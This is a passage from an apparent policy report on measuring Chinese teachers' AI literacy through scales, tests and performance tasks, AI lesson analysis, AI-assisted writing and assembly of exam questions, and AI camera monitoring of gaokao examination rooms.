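In *Validation of the AI literacy questionnaire for Chinese pre-service teachers*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing questionnaire and tested it on 341 student teachers in Guangdong, most of them women in their third year. Its 24 statements fall into five groups: ethics, commitment to using AI, confidence in one's own ability, application of knowledge, and motivation. At least two of these groups concern attitude more than ability. They would help a trainer choose a suitable course, since an anxious teacher needs a different one from a bored teacher, but someone who is keen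 on AI and bad at checking it could still get a high total.

Researchers have also used such scales with serving teachers. *Development and validation of a scale on the difficulties of AI technology* used a 12-statement scale covering awareness, use, evaluation and ethics with primary and secondary teachers. The scale's Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.959 out of 1. The 24-statement scale in *AI literacy and innovative work behavior among Chinese university teachers* had an alpha of 0.973.

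These figures are higher than many examinations achieve, but they are less impressive than they look. Alpha depends on the number of statements, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

alpha = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The scale has 12 statements and an alpha of 0.959, which implies an average correlation of about 0.66 between statements. Teachers who agree with a statement about using AI therefore tend to agree with one about ethics too, although these are quite different abilities. The scale may mostly be a very consistent measure of general confidence.

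The subject a teacher teaches also matters. *The development and validation of the artificial intelligence literacy scale* (Gao and Wang, 2026) presents a scale for English teachers in Chinese middle schools, built because most existing tools concentrate on science and technology subjects. A separate scale for every subject would make results hard to compare, so a county would probably do better with common questions and a few examples from each subject.

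### Knowledge tests

The best recent knowledge test for Chinese-speaking teachers comes from Taiwan. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 multiple-choice questions, each set in a teaching situation, and analysed answers from 288 serving and student teachers. They then removed the weaker questions, leaving 18 in three groups: understanding concepts, judging what AI can do, and using it practically and ethically.

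Alpha was 0.85 for the whole test, but between 0.63 and 0.78 for the three groups. The total score is therefore fairly dependable, but a teacher's scores for the separate groups could easily change on another day. Nineteen people scored too high for the test to distinguish between them.

One question is which of four tasks about a video game suits a chatbot set to a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied. The answer is brainstorming new character designs. Many chatbots do not show ordinary users this setting, so a teacher could get the question wrong and still use AI well.

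Mainland authorities would need to adapt the test and trial their own version, with questions based on the 2025 guide to generative AI. The original participants were volunteers who each received a small gift card, and the questions do not differ by subject or level of school. The paper also misreports its sample. It gives the share of student teachers as 27.1 per cent of the 358 participants and 46.5 per cent of the 288 whose answers it analysed, which would mean more student teachers in the smaller group than in the larger one.

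### Performance-based tasks

There appear to be no published validation results for any performance-based test of AI literacy in Chinese teachers. The most developed example is an American test, Futurenav Adapt AI, released in February 2026 by ETS, which produces the licensing tests that 46 states use. According to *Do Teachers Have the Skills to Use AI?* (Sparks, 2026), teachers decide which pupil information they may put into an AI data tool, then work with a chatbot to develop a lesson plan, and finally discuss with a virtual AI coach how they made the plan. The test usually takes less than 30 minutes.

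ETS tried the test on 75 secondary teachers of English, mathematics, history and English as a second language. A sample of that size is large enough to find confusing instructions but too small to establish how reliable the scores are. For instance, if two sets of scores from 75 people had a correlation of 0.80, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.70 to 0.87. ETS did not design the test for licensing or other high-stakes decisions.

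Markers need to see how the teacher worked, because an AI system can write a good lesson plan for someone who contributes almost nothing. The task in *Designing for AI literacy* covers how participants write a request, improve it over several attempts, justify their choices and consider ethics. A Chinese version could collect the whole exchange with the chatbot and ask the teacher to explain two changes. This version would take longer to mark but would be much harder to pass by accident.

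| Method | Example | People tested | Structure | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Scale in *Development and validation of a scale on the difficulties of AI technology* | Primary and secondary teachers in service | 12 statements, 4 groups | Alpha 0.959 |
| Knowledge test | Zhang and colleagues | 288 serving and student teachers in Taiwan | 18 questions, 3 groups | Alpha 0.85 |
| Performance task | ETS test described by Sparks | 75 secondary teachers in the United States | 3 modules | No figure reported |

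### How far self-ratings can mislead

The Taiwanese teachers also rated their own AI literacy on 13 statements. The correlations between these ratings and their test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

To see what this means in practice, suppose self-ratings and test scores both follow the bell curve. The share of teachers in the top half by self-rating who are also in the top half by test score is then:

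½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π

A correlation of 0.30 would give about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The highest correlation from Taiwan, 0.24, gives 58 per cent, and the lowest gives 52 per cent.

Suppose a county has 1,000 teachers and offers 500 training places to those who rate their own AI literacy lowest. At a correlation of 0.24, about 289 of the places would go to teachers who are actually in the bottom half, compared with 250 in a lottery. The other 211 teachers in the bottom half would miss out because they overrated themselves.

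Some of the mismatch comes from random measurement error, which lowers the correlation between the two scores. Correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.24 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Even then, only about three in five of the teachers in the top half by self-rating would also be in the top half on the other score.

However, *Meta AI literacy scale*, which did not focus on teachers, found that self-ratings correlated with scores on an AI literacy test, apparently because part of the scale asks people how much they know about AI. The Taiwanese results fit this pattern, since the strongest correlation was between self-rated and tested knowledge of concepts. Self-rated skill in using AI correlated at only 0.10 with the score for practical and ethical use. People seem to judge what they know about AI slightly better than how well they use it.

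Comparing self-ratings with real use of AI, which multiple-choice questions do not measure, gives a similar result. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-ratings did not predict how well they managed their use of AI during a science task or how well they did in the end. The participants were students rather than teachers, and the researchers advise caution about the lack of an effect.

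Zhang and colleagues identified 43 of the 288 teachers as overestimating their AI literacy and 59 as underestimating it. Analysing separately the 186 who had already studied AI literacy, they found 75 who rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. They found no such group among the 102 who had not. The study tested everyone only once, so it cannot show that courses cause overconfidence. But a county that gives teachers the same questionnaire before and after training could easily mistake a rise in confidence for a rise in skill.

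### Matching training to results

A single total score is not much help in choosing a course, because a teacher who writes good prompts but uploads pupils' names needs different help from one who is careful with data but has never used a chatbot. However, giving a separate score for each skill requires many questions. In the Taiwanese test, the reliability of a single question works out at about 0.24, so each score would need about 13 such questions to reach 0.80.

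Futian would need 559 questions to get a score that reliable on each of its 43 observation points. The points may work better as a list of things to look for in lessons. For a test, it seems best to report on three or four broad areas, such as checking AI output, protecting data and planning lessons, and let a trainer explore the details with the teacher.

A wrong recommendation should also be easy to correct. A teacher who finds the assigned course too easy could take its final task on the first day and move to a harder course. This would cost the county much less than trying to perfect the original test.

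### What the results are used for

The wording of the Chinese Ministry of Education's plan suggests that the assessments are meant to diagnose what teachers need to learn. In translation, it says localities and schools are to improve teachers' abilities "in a targeted manner based on the assessment results". But the plan doesn't forbid localities from using the results for promotion or registration, and a ready-made score is tempting to anyone who has to rank teachers.

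If results were linked to promotion, self-ratings would become useless, because candidates would have a reason to strongly agree with every statement. Teachers would share the questions from a knowledge test, and companies would sell preparation for it. Performance tasks are harder to rehearse, but a colleague or an AI system could complete one for a teacher working at home, so the county would have to supervise the tasks. It would also need an appeals process and a passing score it could defend.

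Even a test with no formal consequences creates incentives to misrepresent skills. Some teachers will exaggerate theirs if a low score means attending a course on a Saturday, while a school that hopes for extra funding may prefer its staff to score poorly. Counties can reduce these incentives by offering the course during working hours and not basing budgets on the scores.

In China Education Daily, 彭 (2026) argues in *AI时代提升中小学教师人机协同育人素养* against reducing teachers' professional growth to training hours and certificates. 黄郭, in the same newspaper, wants rules on how schools use technical indicators in appraising teachers, so that data do not decide everything, and wants appraisal to include individual guidance and emotional care for pupils. Both positions would be hard to reconcile with an AI score in a promotion file.

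A reasonable rule would be to give individual results only to the teacher and the person arranging the training, and to give schools results only for groups of at least ten. ETS's dashboard, by contrast, gives administrators scores for individuals as well as groups, so they can decide whom to train or coach first. That is convenient, but administrators who also decide promotions could use the scores for that too.

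### Analysing lessons with AI

Item 7 suggests another source of evidence by proposing that AI analyse teachers' behaviour in class to help them teach better. CSET's introduction to its translation describes the plan's applications less favourably, including "improving the effectiveness of classroom surveillance of teachers and students" among them, and the same equipment could be used for either teaching support or surveillance.

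A typical system records the lesson, transcribes it and separates the teacher's voice from the pupils'. It labels what each person says, for example as an open question, an instruction or praise. Some systems also use video to count raised hands or follow the teacher around the room. The resulting report may show how long the teacher talked, how many open questions they asked, how long they waited for answers and how often they built on a pupil's idea. Newer systems can pass the whole transcript to a language model, which writes comments on the lesson.

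Each step can introduce mistakes. Pupils' speech is especially difficult because forty children in a noisy room sit at different distances from the microphone and often talk at once. Errors also matter more when the system is looking for something rare. Suppose ten of a teacher's 200 utterances in a lesson are open questions. A system that finds 90 per cent of them, and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the other utterances as open questions, will report nine real ones and nine or ten false ones. About half of the open questions it reports will be false, even though its overall accuracy is about 95 per cent.

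An accurate count can still be misleading. For example, a system that gives higher scores for talk and interaction would probably rate the silent opening of the year 9 lesson on folding a circle as the weakest part of the lesson.

One lesson is also too little evidence for judging a teacher, whether a person or software analyses it. In *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012), Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger found that one trained observer's score for one lesson had a reliability of about 0.37 under a widely used American framework. With four lessons and different observers, it rose to about 0.67. Software may score more consistently than people, but teachers will still have good and bad days. In *如何提升教师驾驭AI的能力*, 王 (2026) advises headteachers not to judge a teacher on the success or failure of a single lesson.

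王 also describes a sensible way to use these systems. Teachers first examine pupils' answers and classroom interactions themselves, then compare their conclusions with the AI analysis. If the two disagree, the teacher and colleagues watch that part of the recording again. They choose one or two things to improve, and the teacher gives the lesson again. Experts told 杨 that teachers who keep adjusting their lessons to an AI system's standards may gradually lose their own judgement, and this method should help reduce that risk.

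Private feedback of this kind can change teaching. Dorottya Demszky and colleagues' *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?* (2023) reports a randomised trial with 1,136 volunteer instructors on an online programming course. Automated feedback led them to build on students' contributions 13 per cent more often. However, the instructors taught small online groups, where the sound is much clearer than in a school classroom, and nobody used the feedback to appraise them.

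Zhejiang University has gone further towards supervision. Its system combines timetabling data, recorded classes, activity on the learning platform, students' evaluations and teaching supervisors' reports, according to an abstract in the programme of a university alliance, 长三角高校教师教学发展联盟 (2026), *2026年夏季论坛嘉宾简介与发言摘要*. It is meant to identify problems, diagnose their causes and suggest improvements for each teacher, with experts' judgement alongside the AI. The abstract gives no accuracy figures. Combining the sources probably improves the advice, but it also creates a detailed file on every lecturer that could be used in a contract dispute.

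Concern about surveillance is reasonable even if the current managers have good intentions. 黄郭 notes that some AI products for education focus too much on monitoring and data entry, and too little on what teachers need. A teacher who knows that software is scoring every lesson may also avoid trying new methods, or ask pointless open questions to raise the score.

Schools could let teachers choose which lessons to record, delete the recordings after analysis, and keep the reports out of appraisals. Primary schools also need consent from pupils' parents or guardians, as well as the teacher's agreement, because China's Personal Information Protection Law treats the data of children under 14 as sensitive and requires this consent.

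### Teaching awards

Item 5 ends with awards, which recognise outstanding work and so reveal little about the average teacher, though they do influence how ambitious schools spend their time. The rules for the 2026 national award in basic education encourage provinces to recommend projects in AI education, among other themes, but also require two, four or six years of tested practice, depending on the class of award.

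The rules count these years from the day a school formally starts using the new teaching plan. Any trial period counts, but time spent discussing and designing the plan does not. Provinces had to submit their entries by 10 July 2026. If the years run up to that date, a first-class project must have started by July 2022 and a special-award project by July 2020. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a project that grew out of it could win a second-class award at most, and only if the school had started by summer 2024.

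Schools with older AI projects, such as programming courses or speech recognition for language practice, have a better chance. Exaggerating a project's age is risky because the ministry publishes the entries for 90 days and anyone can challenge the dates.

The waiting period is reasonable because many classroom innovations disappear when the enthusiastic teacher who started them moves on. It is awkward for generative AI projects, though, because a school will probably change its tools several times in four years. Judges could ask whether the teaching method stayed the same and kept working as the tools changed. The awards are normally given every four years. If the 2030 round has the same deadline, a project that began with the national training in October 2026 would be about three months short of the waiting period for a first-class award.

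Teachers can get recognition sooner through a national digital literacy activity, now in its thirtieth edition. For its section on AI lessons, teachers submit a lesson design, a recording of at least 30 minutes, their slides and a reflection on the lesson. These materials are good evidence of what a teacher can do on a chosen day with time to prepare. The activity also has a separate category for short teaching videos. Its guide, 教育部教育技术与资源发展中心 (2026), *2026年全国师生数字素养提升实践活动（第三十届教师活动）指南*, encourages new technology in this category but excludes videos made only with generative AI or taught entirely by an AI agent.

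The organisers say the activity is for exchange and display, so they issue certificates of participation instead of prizes. But Guangdong's education department plans to use the national results to decide provincial prize levels. The province already awards many prizes for this kind of work. *从“有形覆盖”到“有效覆盖”* (孙, 2026) reports that the province collected 1,131 outstanding cases of improving teachers' digital literacy in three years and gave 64 of this year's cases a special prize.

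## Writing questions and assembling papers with AI

The first two uses of AI in item 8 are writing questions and assembling papers. How much AI can help with them depends on the examination. A teacher can write a class test at home, but the people who write a national paper work under guard.

### How panels write a national paper

The best-documented case is the university entrance examination, the gaokao, for which 12.9 million people registered in 2026. The South China Morning Post's *Why armed China police and extraordinary security surround key national gaokao exam* describes how the papers are prepared, citing the state broadcaster CCTV. About three months before the examination, officials select a small number of senior teachers from schools and universities and take them to isolated places around Beijing, such as military facilities or prisons. The teachers stay there without internet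 access until candidates have sat the examination, and can call their families only on supervised landlines. Prisons print most of the papers, and armed guards escort them across the country.

Exam secrecy begins with writing the questions. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *教育部关于做好2023年普通高校招生工作的通知* (2023), a notice on university admissions, lists question writing first among the stages that officials must protect, ahead of printing, transport, storage and marking. At a conference on the 2026 gaokao, government agencies again called for rigorous oversight of the exam papers, China Daily reported.

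The panels also have to write papers that follow the curriculum without being predictable. The ministry's examinations authority wrote in its commentary on the 2026 mathematics papers that the weight of each topic roughly matched its share of teaching time. It had also changed the usual form of the analytic geometry questions so that pupils could not score well just by memorising question types and formulas.

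Much less is publicly known about how the authority writes the teacher qualification papers. If its panels work under similar rules, they cannot use an ordinary chatbot, because it runs on a company's servers. They would need a model on their own computers, and those computers would have to stay on site until the examination was over.

### Where AI is already in use

As of December 2026, no national or provincial examinations authority was known to have announced that it uses AI to write questions for the gaokao or the teacher qualification examination. The June research call still lists a specialised AI model that examination bodies would run on their own systems as a subject for study and pilot trials. The call also covers new types of gaokao question in Chinese, mathematics and English that suit the age of AI.

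Shanghai's examinations authority has worked on AI with a university research team since the end of 2023. According to a procurement document from June 2026, their projects have covered estimating the properties of gaokao questions, checking admissions, answering enquiries and marking, but not writing questions.

In Guangdong, researchers from a university, a company and the provincial examinations authority used generative AI to sort candidates' methods and mistakes on a question from a 2023 gaokao mathematics paper. This could help question writers, since candidates' actual mistakes are a good source of wrong options for multiple-choice questions.

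Schools and colleges are already buying question-writing software. A 2026 bid to equip a vocational school in Guangxi includes a teaching platform, priced at 199,500 yuan, that writes questions, assembles papers and evaluates their quality. A mistake in a class test matters much less than one in a formal examination, because the teacher can correct it the next day.

Some online sellers of practice papers have claimed that AI can forecast up to 80 per cent of gaokao questions, according to the China Media Project. Chen Zhiwen, a member of a national committee on examinations, called this a marketing gimmick, but added that the gaokao does follow certain patterns. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025 that other sellers claimed to have secret information from teachers who helped to set the papers. The ministry warned families about AI predictions again in June 2026, according to Xinhua's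 *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026).

Testing companies abroad have moved faster. Gonthier (2025), in *The State of Assessment in 2025*, describes that year as the one when the industry went from talking about AI to using it to develop examination content. Gonthier is the chief assessment officer of ETS, so this may be a generous account of the whole industry.

### From specification to question bank

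Writing a question with AI takes roughly six steps. Suppose the examinations authority wants a two-mark question on the 2025 guide's rule against leaving the final assessment of a composition to AI.

The panel specifies which rule to test, how hard the question should be and what to avoid, such as product names. More precise specifications tend to produce better drafts. In a Chinese study of two university computing courses, questions based on a single narrow point were better than those based on a broad topic.

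**Generation.** The model receives the specification, the text of the rule and perhaps one or two good examples, and then writes several drafts. Without the text, the model relies on memory and may misstate the rule.

Expert reviewers who answer a draft question without seeing the key might find that it has two defensible answers, for example "use the AI comments as a reference and grade the composition yourself" and "ask a colleague to grade it". *Technical innovations and practical challenges in automatic item generation* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for expert review that includes factual accuracy, a single correct answer, believable wrong options, fairness to different groups and no close resemblance to the source question.

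In a trial, candidates answer the question as an unscored part of a real paper. If 300 candidates try it and 70 per cent answer correctly, the true figure is probably between about 65 and 75 per cent. A trial also shows whether stronger candidates do better on the question than weaker ones.

Statisticians use the answers to estimate the question's difficulty on a common scale, so that they can compare it with questions from other years.

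The question goes into a secure bank with its answer key, source, statistics and dates of use. For AI-written questions, the bank should also record the model, the instructions it received and everyone who saw the drafts.

The trial is the hardest step to reconcile with Chinese practice. A panel in seclusion can try questions on its own members, but they are very different from ordinary candidates. A trial with real candidates exposes the questions months or years before they are used for scoring.

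### How AI-written questions compare

Many AI-written first drafts fail expert review. In the studies that Han and colleagues collected, experts accepted 58 per cent of one system's material for English reading tests, but only 92 of another's 400 logical reasoning questions (23 per cent). The Chinese computing study, which used Baidu's ERNIE-Bot 4.0 and textbook extracts, had an acceptance rate of 86.47 per cent. To get 29 usable questions, a panel would need about 50 drafts at the 58 per cent rate and about 126 at the 23 per cent rate. These systems are now old, and current models should make fewer mistakes.

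AI-written questions that pass review can be nearly as good as human-written ones. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) compared AI-written and human-written multiple-choice questions in Portuguese and found no statistically significant difference in difficulty or in how well they separated strong pupils from weak ones, though the human-written questions did slightly better on both measures. Pupils also chose a wider range of wrong options in the human-written questions, which suggests that people were better at writing believable wrong answers.

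*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) analysed 17 questions that GPT-4o had written for a university course and judged them comparable to human-written ones, though it had no human-written test for direct comparison. The questions were also very easy. Their average difficulty was −4.31 on a scale where 0 usually represents an average candidate and most candidates fall between −2 and 2, so an average student would have about a 96 per cent chance of answering a typical question correctly. Questions this easy can confirm that a class has learned the basics, but they are nearly useless for deciding who should pass a competitive examination.

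AI saves time on drafting. In a medical study that Han and colleagues cite, it cut the time to write a question from 30 to 60 minutes down to 5 to 15. The AI-assisted questions were about as hard as the others; students answered 71 per cent of them correctly, compared with 72 per cent of the others. The time saved is large for a school that needs hundreds of practice questions, but for the 29 multiple-choice questions in a national paper it would be at most about 27 hours, which is very little for a panel that spends three months in seclusion.

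### Predicting difficulty without a trial

If AI could predict how hard a question would be, a panel would not need to show the question to candidates in advance. Researchers have tried two main approaches, and both appear in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026). In the first, a model acts as a judge and rates a question's difficulty or picks the harder of two questions. In the second, the model acts as a candidate, and researchers estimate difficulty from its answers and uncertainty.

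The second approach is limited because a model that answers everything correctly reveals little about where human candidates will go wrong. Researchers therefore try to make models imitate candidates of different abilities. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found encouraging correlations between simulated and real difficulty. It concluded that models are useful for low-stakes tests but cannot yet replace human trials in high-stakes ones.

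The difficulty of exam questions is hard to predict. Victoria Yaneva and colleagues reported that the best entry in a 2024 competition to predict the difficulty of American medical licensing questions had a typical error of 0.299, about 4 per cent lower than the 0.311 from guessing the average every time. Methods have advanced since then, but even a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and real difficulty would leave typical errors about 71 per cent as large as those from guessing the average.

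A panel also needs to know how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones, which is called its discrimination. A hard question may do this badly, for instance if its wording confuses everyone. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) found that models estimated difficulty reasonably well but were notably worse at predicting discrimination. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points to the same weakness in reading tests. It also cites earlier studies that found mismatches between the mistakes of simulated candidates and those of real people.

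For now, predictions of difficulty are probably most useful for planning trials of new questions. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) explains that when nobody knows how hard the new questions are, different groups of candidates may receive trial papers of unequal difficulty. A rough prediction would help spread the hard questions evenly across the papers.

### Assembling a paper

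Once a bank has reliable statistics, choosing questions becomes a mathematical problem. The usual starting point is item response theory, which places candidates' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. In its two-parameter model, the probability that a candidate of ability θ answers correctly is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. When a candidate's ability equals the difficulty, the candidate has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. With a higher *a*, that chance changes more sharply around that point.

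The information a question provides about a candidate is:

information = a²P(1 − P)

Suppose *a* is 1.5. If the difficulty matches the candidate's ability, P is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.56. If the question is two units harder, P falls to about 0.047 and the information to 0.10. Nearly everyone at that ability level gets the harder question wrong, so examiners learn little from a wrong answer.

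Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Twenty matching questions give a standard error of 0.30, while 20 questions that are two units too hard give 0.70. It would take about 111 of the harder questions to reach 0.30.

For a pass-or-fail examination such as the teacher qualification test, the software should select questions that provide the most information near the pass line. The gaokao has to rank candidates at every level, so its questions need to provide information across the whole range of ability.

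The best questions on paper may all cover the same topic, so the software also has to follow rules. Suppose it must choose three of these six questions for a paper with the pass line at 0:

| Question | Topic | *a* | *b* | Information at the pass line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Law | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| B | Law | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| C | Law | 1.2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| D | Ethics | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E | Ethics | 1.5 | 2 | 0.10 |
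| F | Ethics | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |

Without rules, it would choose A, B and C, for a total of 1.41. If the paper needs at least one ethics question, the best choice is A, B and D, with a total of 1.30. If A also reveals the answer to B, the two cannot appear together, and the best choice becomes A, C and D, with 1.17. If D appeared last year and the authority limits reuse, F replaces D and the total falls to 1.08.

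Anyone can solve this example by hand. But there are around 10⁴⁴ ways to choose 29 questions from a bank of 400, so real assembly needs optimisation software. Each question gets a 1 if it is in the paper and a 0 if it is not, and the software searches for the most informative combination that satisfies every rule on content, length and reuse. This method is much older than chatbots and does not need a language model. A person can also easily check the finished paper against each rule by counting.

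Automated assembly depends on accurate question statistics. If the software places a question with discrimination *a* = 1.5 at the pass line but its real difficulty is one unit higher, the question provides 0.34 units of information there instead of 0.56, a loss of about 40 per cent. The software also tends to choose questions with overestimated discrimination, because they appear to be the most informative. A paper assembled from AI predictions could therefore be much less precise than it appears.

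### What goes wrong

Wrong answer keys are the most serious fault because candidates who know the subject lose marks. If 1 per cent of the questions that pass review still have a wrong key, a paper with 29 multiple-choice questions has about a 25 per cent chance of containing at least one. In a trial, the usual sign is that strong candidates do worse than weak ones on that question. If 40 per cent of the top group and 55 per cent of the bottom group choose the official answer, someone should check the key first.

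If a question is not trialled, several people and several different AI models can answer it independently. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. A pupil in Tianjin told Xinhua that AI sometimes gave her wrong steps for adapted gaokao questions, the kind a panel would write.

**Near-copies** of published examination questions are likely because the text that models learn from includes those questions. Software can search old papers and textbooks for matching phrases, but it may miss a question that keeps the same reasoning and changes the names and numbers. Panels should therefore compare the steps needed to solve a question as well as its wording. In a trial, a near-copy may be surprisingly easy for candidates who used a particular practice book.

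A narrow style of question helps coaching companies. If the correct option is usually the longest or most cautious, candidates can learn to choose it without reading the case. The authority can test for this by showing volunteers only the answer options. With four options, they should be right about 25 per cent of the time by guessing, and a much higher score means that the wording of the options reveals the answer. Scores that rise on one type of question but not on the rest of the paper are another warning sign.

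Coaching companies could also give the same syllabus to the same public model and produce thousands of similar questions. Even if these matched only the patterns of the exam questions and not their exact wording, they would undo the examinations authority's effort to make drilling less useful.

**Leaks through outside services** may go unnoticed until a question appears online. A teacher who pastes a draft into a public chatbot to improve the wording has sent it outside the secure system, even if the company never misuses it. Contracts can reduce the risk. For example, a university's 2026 specification for an AI teaching system, which includes question writing, forbids the supplier to train models on the university's materials or share them without permission. That is reasonable protection for coursework, but a national panel cannot rely on a contract, because suing the supplier after a leak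 would not make the paper secret again.

Running the model on the panel's own computers prevents this kind of leak, but if staff train the model on secret questions, it may reproduce them for the next user. The authority should keep unused questions out of training and protect the model's logs as carefully as the exam paper.

### How far to go

There is a good case for limiting AI to drafts and practice papers for now. Schools get most of the time savings, and mistakes in their papers are easy to correct. A national exam panel would save little time and add a new source of error, and AI predictions are not good enough for it to skip trialling the questions. The public may also trust a paper less if it knows that software wrote the questions.

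But this limit should not be permanent. A large question bank would let the authority prepare several papers of equal difficulty and replace one at short notice if it leaked. People write questions too slowly to fill such a bank easily. AI could help fill it and quickly replace outdated questions about technology.

A national panel should probably first use AI to check questions. An offline model could try to solve each human-written question, look for a second correct answer and compare the draft with old papers. If it caught 80 per cent of the wrong keys in the earlier example, the chance of a paper containing one would fall from about 25 to 6 per cent. Panel members would still decide what to change, and a false alarm would take only a few minutes of their time.

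The multiple-choice part of the teacher qualification examination would be a better place than the gaokao to try AI-written questions next. Candidates can resit it sooner, and the AI questions could be unscored at first. Reviewers should not know which questions came from AI. If the AI questions measured candidates near the pass line as precisely as the human-written ones, and led to no more complaints or answer-key corrections over several sittings, the authority could start counting them toward candidates' scores.

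## Monitoring examination rooms with AI

Chinese officials use AI far more openly in examination rooms than in writing exam papers. They were already using it there before the Ministry of Education and its partners promoted AI monitoring in item 8 of the action plan. In its January admissions notice, *教育部关于做好2026年普通高校招生工作的通知* (2026), the ministry told provinces to promote "intelligent patrols" of examination rooms. It also wanted better security gates, stronger blocking of radio signals and strict review of exam-room video.

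### From camera to decision

When the software in Guangzhou detects unusual behaviour, it saves a clip of the moments before and after, and a reviewer watches it, according to CCTV's *各地运用多种科技手段严防作弊* (2026). In Hainan, three people at the examination site must agree before treating a candidate as a cheat. An invigilator assigned to the AI system confirms or dismisses the alert, the deputy chief examiner reviews it, and the chief examiner makes the final decision.

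The gaokao systems flag signs of cheating such as whispering and leafing through papers, according to IT之家's *2026年全国高考今日开考，多地启用AI智能巡查系统严防考试作弊* (2026). South China Agricultural University uses similar software in its own examinations to measure how often students turn their heads, how long they look down and how their hands move, according to 谭 and 李's *AI时代如何防考试作弊* (2026). When a measurement falls outside the normal range, patrol staff go to the room to check.

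The longest list of flagged behaviour comes from RFID世界网's *高考硬核防作弊！* (2026), a trade article promoting the supplier 千视通 (Qianshitong). The company has more than 40 detection algorithms and issues alerts at two levels, orange and red.

| Who or what the cameras cover | Examples of what the software flags |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Standing up, starting early, picking up a suspicious object, raising a hand, leaving and returning |
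| Invigilators | Fewer than two in the room, standing in the wrong place, handling papers improperly |
| The secure room for papers | Entry outside permitted hours, the wrong number of people |

An alert for a raised hand is only a reason to look more closely, because candidates raise their hands to ask for help. The checks on invigilators and secure rooms are less ambiguous because they test whether two people are in the room.

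In Qianshitong's system, a small model on a computer at the examination site analyses the video, and a larger model checks blurred or backlit images. Each computer can handle 8 to 64 cameras. The 2026 gaokao had about 348,000 rooms at 7,981 sites, an average of about 44 per site, so a 64-camera unit could cover an average site with one camera per room. This low equipment requirement helps explain why monitoring has spread so quickly.

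If officials conclude that a candidate cheated, the penalty is severe. Under the 2012 version of the ministry's order on misconduct in national examinations, a candidate who breaches discipline loses the marks for one paper, while one who cheats loses the results of every paper in that examination. Serious cases can also lead to a ban of one to three years. Under the Teacher Qualification Regulations, anyone who cheats in the teacher examination loses their results and cannot sit it again for three years.

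### How widely examiners use it

No national figure for coverage seems to be public. Global Times' *2026 gaokao kicks off with high-tech support, expanded academic options for candidates* (2026) refers only to "many examination rooms". Local figures are more precise. For example, 新闻日日睇's *广州2448个高考考场实现AI探头全覆盖* (2026) reports that AI cameras cover all 2,448 gaokao examination rooms in Guangzhou.

| Place | Year | Reported coverage | Source |
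|---|---|---|---|
| Yangjiang, Guangdong | 2025 | All 15 gaokao sites | Xinhua |
| Guangzhou | 2026 | All 2,448 gaokao rooms | 新闻日日睇 |
| Hainan | 2026 | Every gaokao site | CCTV |
| Jiangxi | 2026 | Rooms for all 560,000 candidates | RFID世界网 |

Guangzhou's rooms are about 0.7 per cent of the national total, and Jiangxi's candidates are about 4 per cent of those registered. The trade article also lists Guangdong, Sichuan, Hubei, Hunan and Shandong among "more than ten" provinces that have used AI monitoring at all their gaokao sites since 2025. Its introduction gives the number as "dozens", which is hard to believe because mainland China has only 31 provincial-level regions.

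It is unclear whether the teacher qualification examination uses AI monitoring. The technology Shanghai announced for the September written test is only for checks at the entrance. 果 and 金's report on the December interviews does not mention monitoring. AI monitoring would add little to an interview, because the examiners already watch one candidate at a time.

AI monitoring is more likely in the written test, and professional qualification examinations are a growing market for it, according to the trade article. Schools that host the gaokao may already have suitable cameras. However, suppliers often lease the AI equipment, installing it before an examination and removing it afterwards, so a room with AI monitoring in June may not have it in September.

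### Switching off AI functions during the gaokao

Several Chinese AI companies also turn off functions that could help someone cheat. *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) reports that Tencent's Yuanbao, Kimi, DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao all had restrictions during the 2025 gaokao. The companies aim to stop chatbots from answering photographed exam questions while candidates are still in the room.

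AI companies again disabled answering questions from photos during the 2026 gaokao. On the morning of 7 June, reporters outside a school in Shenzhen sent Doubao a picture of a mock paper. On one phone, Doubao replied that the function was closed to keep the gaokao fair and would reopen after each session. On another, it rejected the picture. 伍 (2026) reports in *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* that Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused after the examination began. The refusals of a mock paper suggest that the companies blocked anything resembling an exam question, probably because they could not have known the real questions.

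The restrictions were narrow. *大厂AI，激战高考* (王璐, 2026) reports that people could still chat by text and ask for help identifying scenery or food. Shandong Economic Radio's *经广时评* (2026) called the measure a consensus among AI companies rather than a blanket ban. Shortly before the examination, a Baidu department said it had received no notice of restrictions, and an iFlytek employee had no definite information. The restrictions therefore seem more like a loose custom than a detailed order, although officials may have given some companies private instructions.

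Xie Yongjiang, an internet law scholar in Beijing, argues that AI could magnify even the smallest loophole in an examination. No public evidence shows how much cheating the switch-off prevents, and it inconveniences younger pupils who use the same function for homework. But it lasts only a few hours at a time and puts no individual under suspicion, so even a small benefit would probably justify it.

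### Accuracy

None of the official accounts of the 2026 gaokao gives an error rate for AI monitoring or the number of alerts. The trade article's figures cover speed and scale. Qianshitong's system reportedly raises an alert within half a second and becomes more accurate with use, but the article does not say how often its alerts are wrong.

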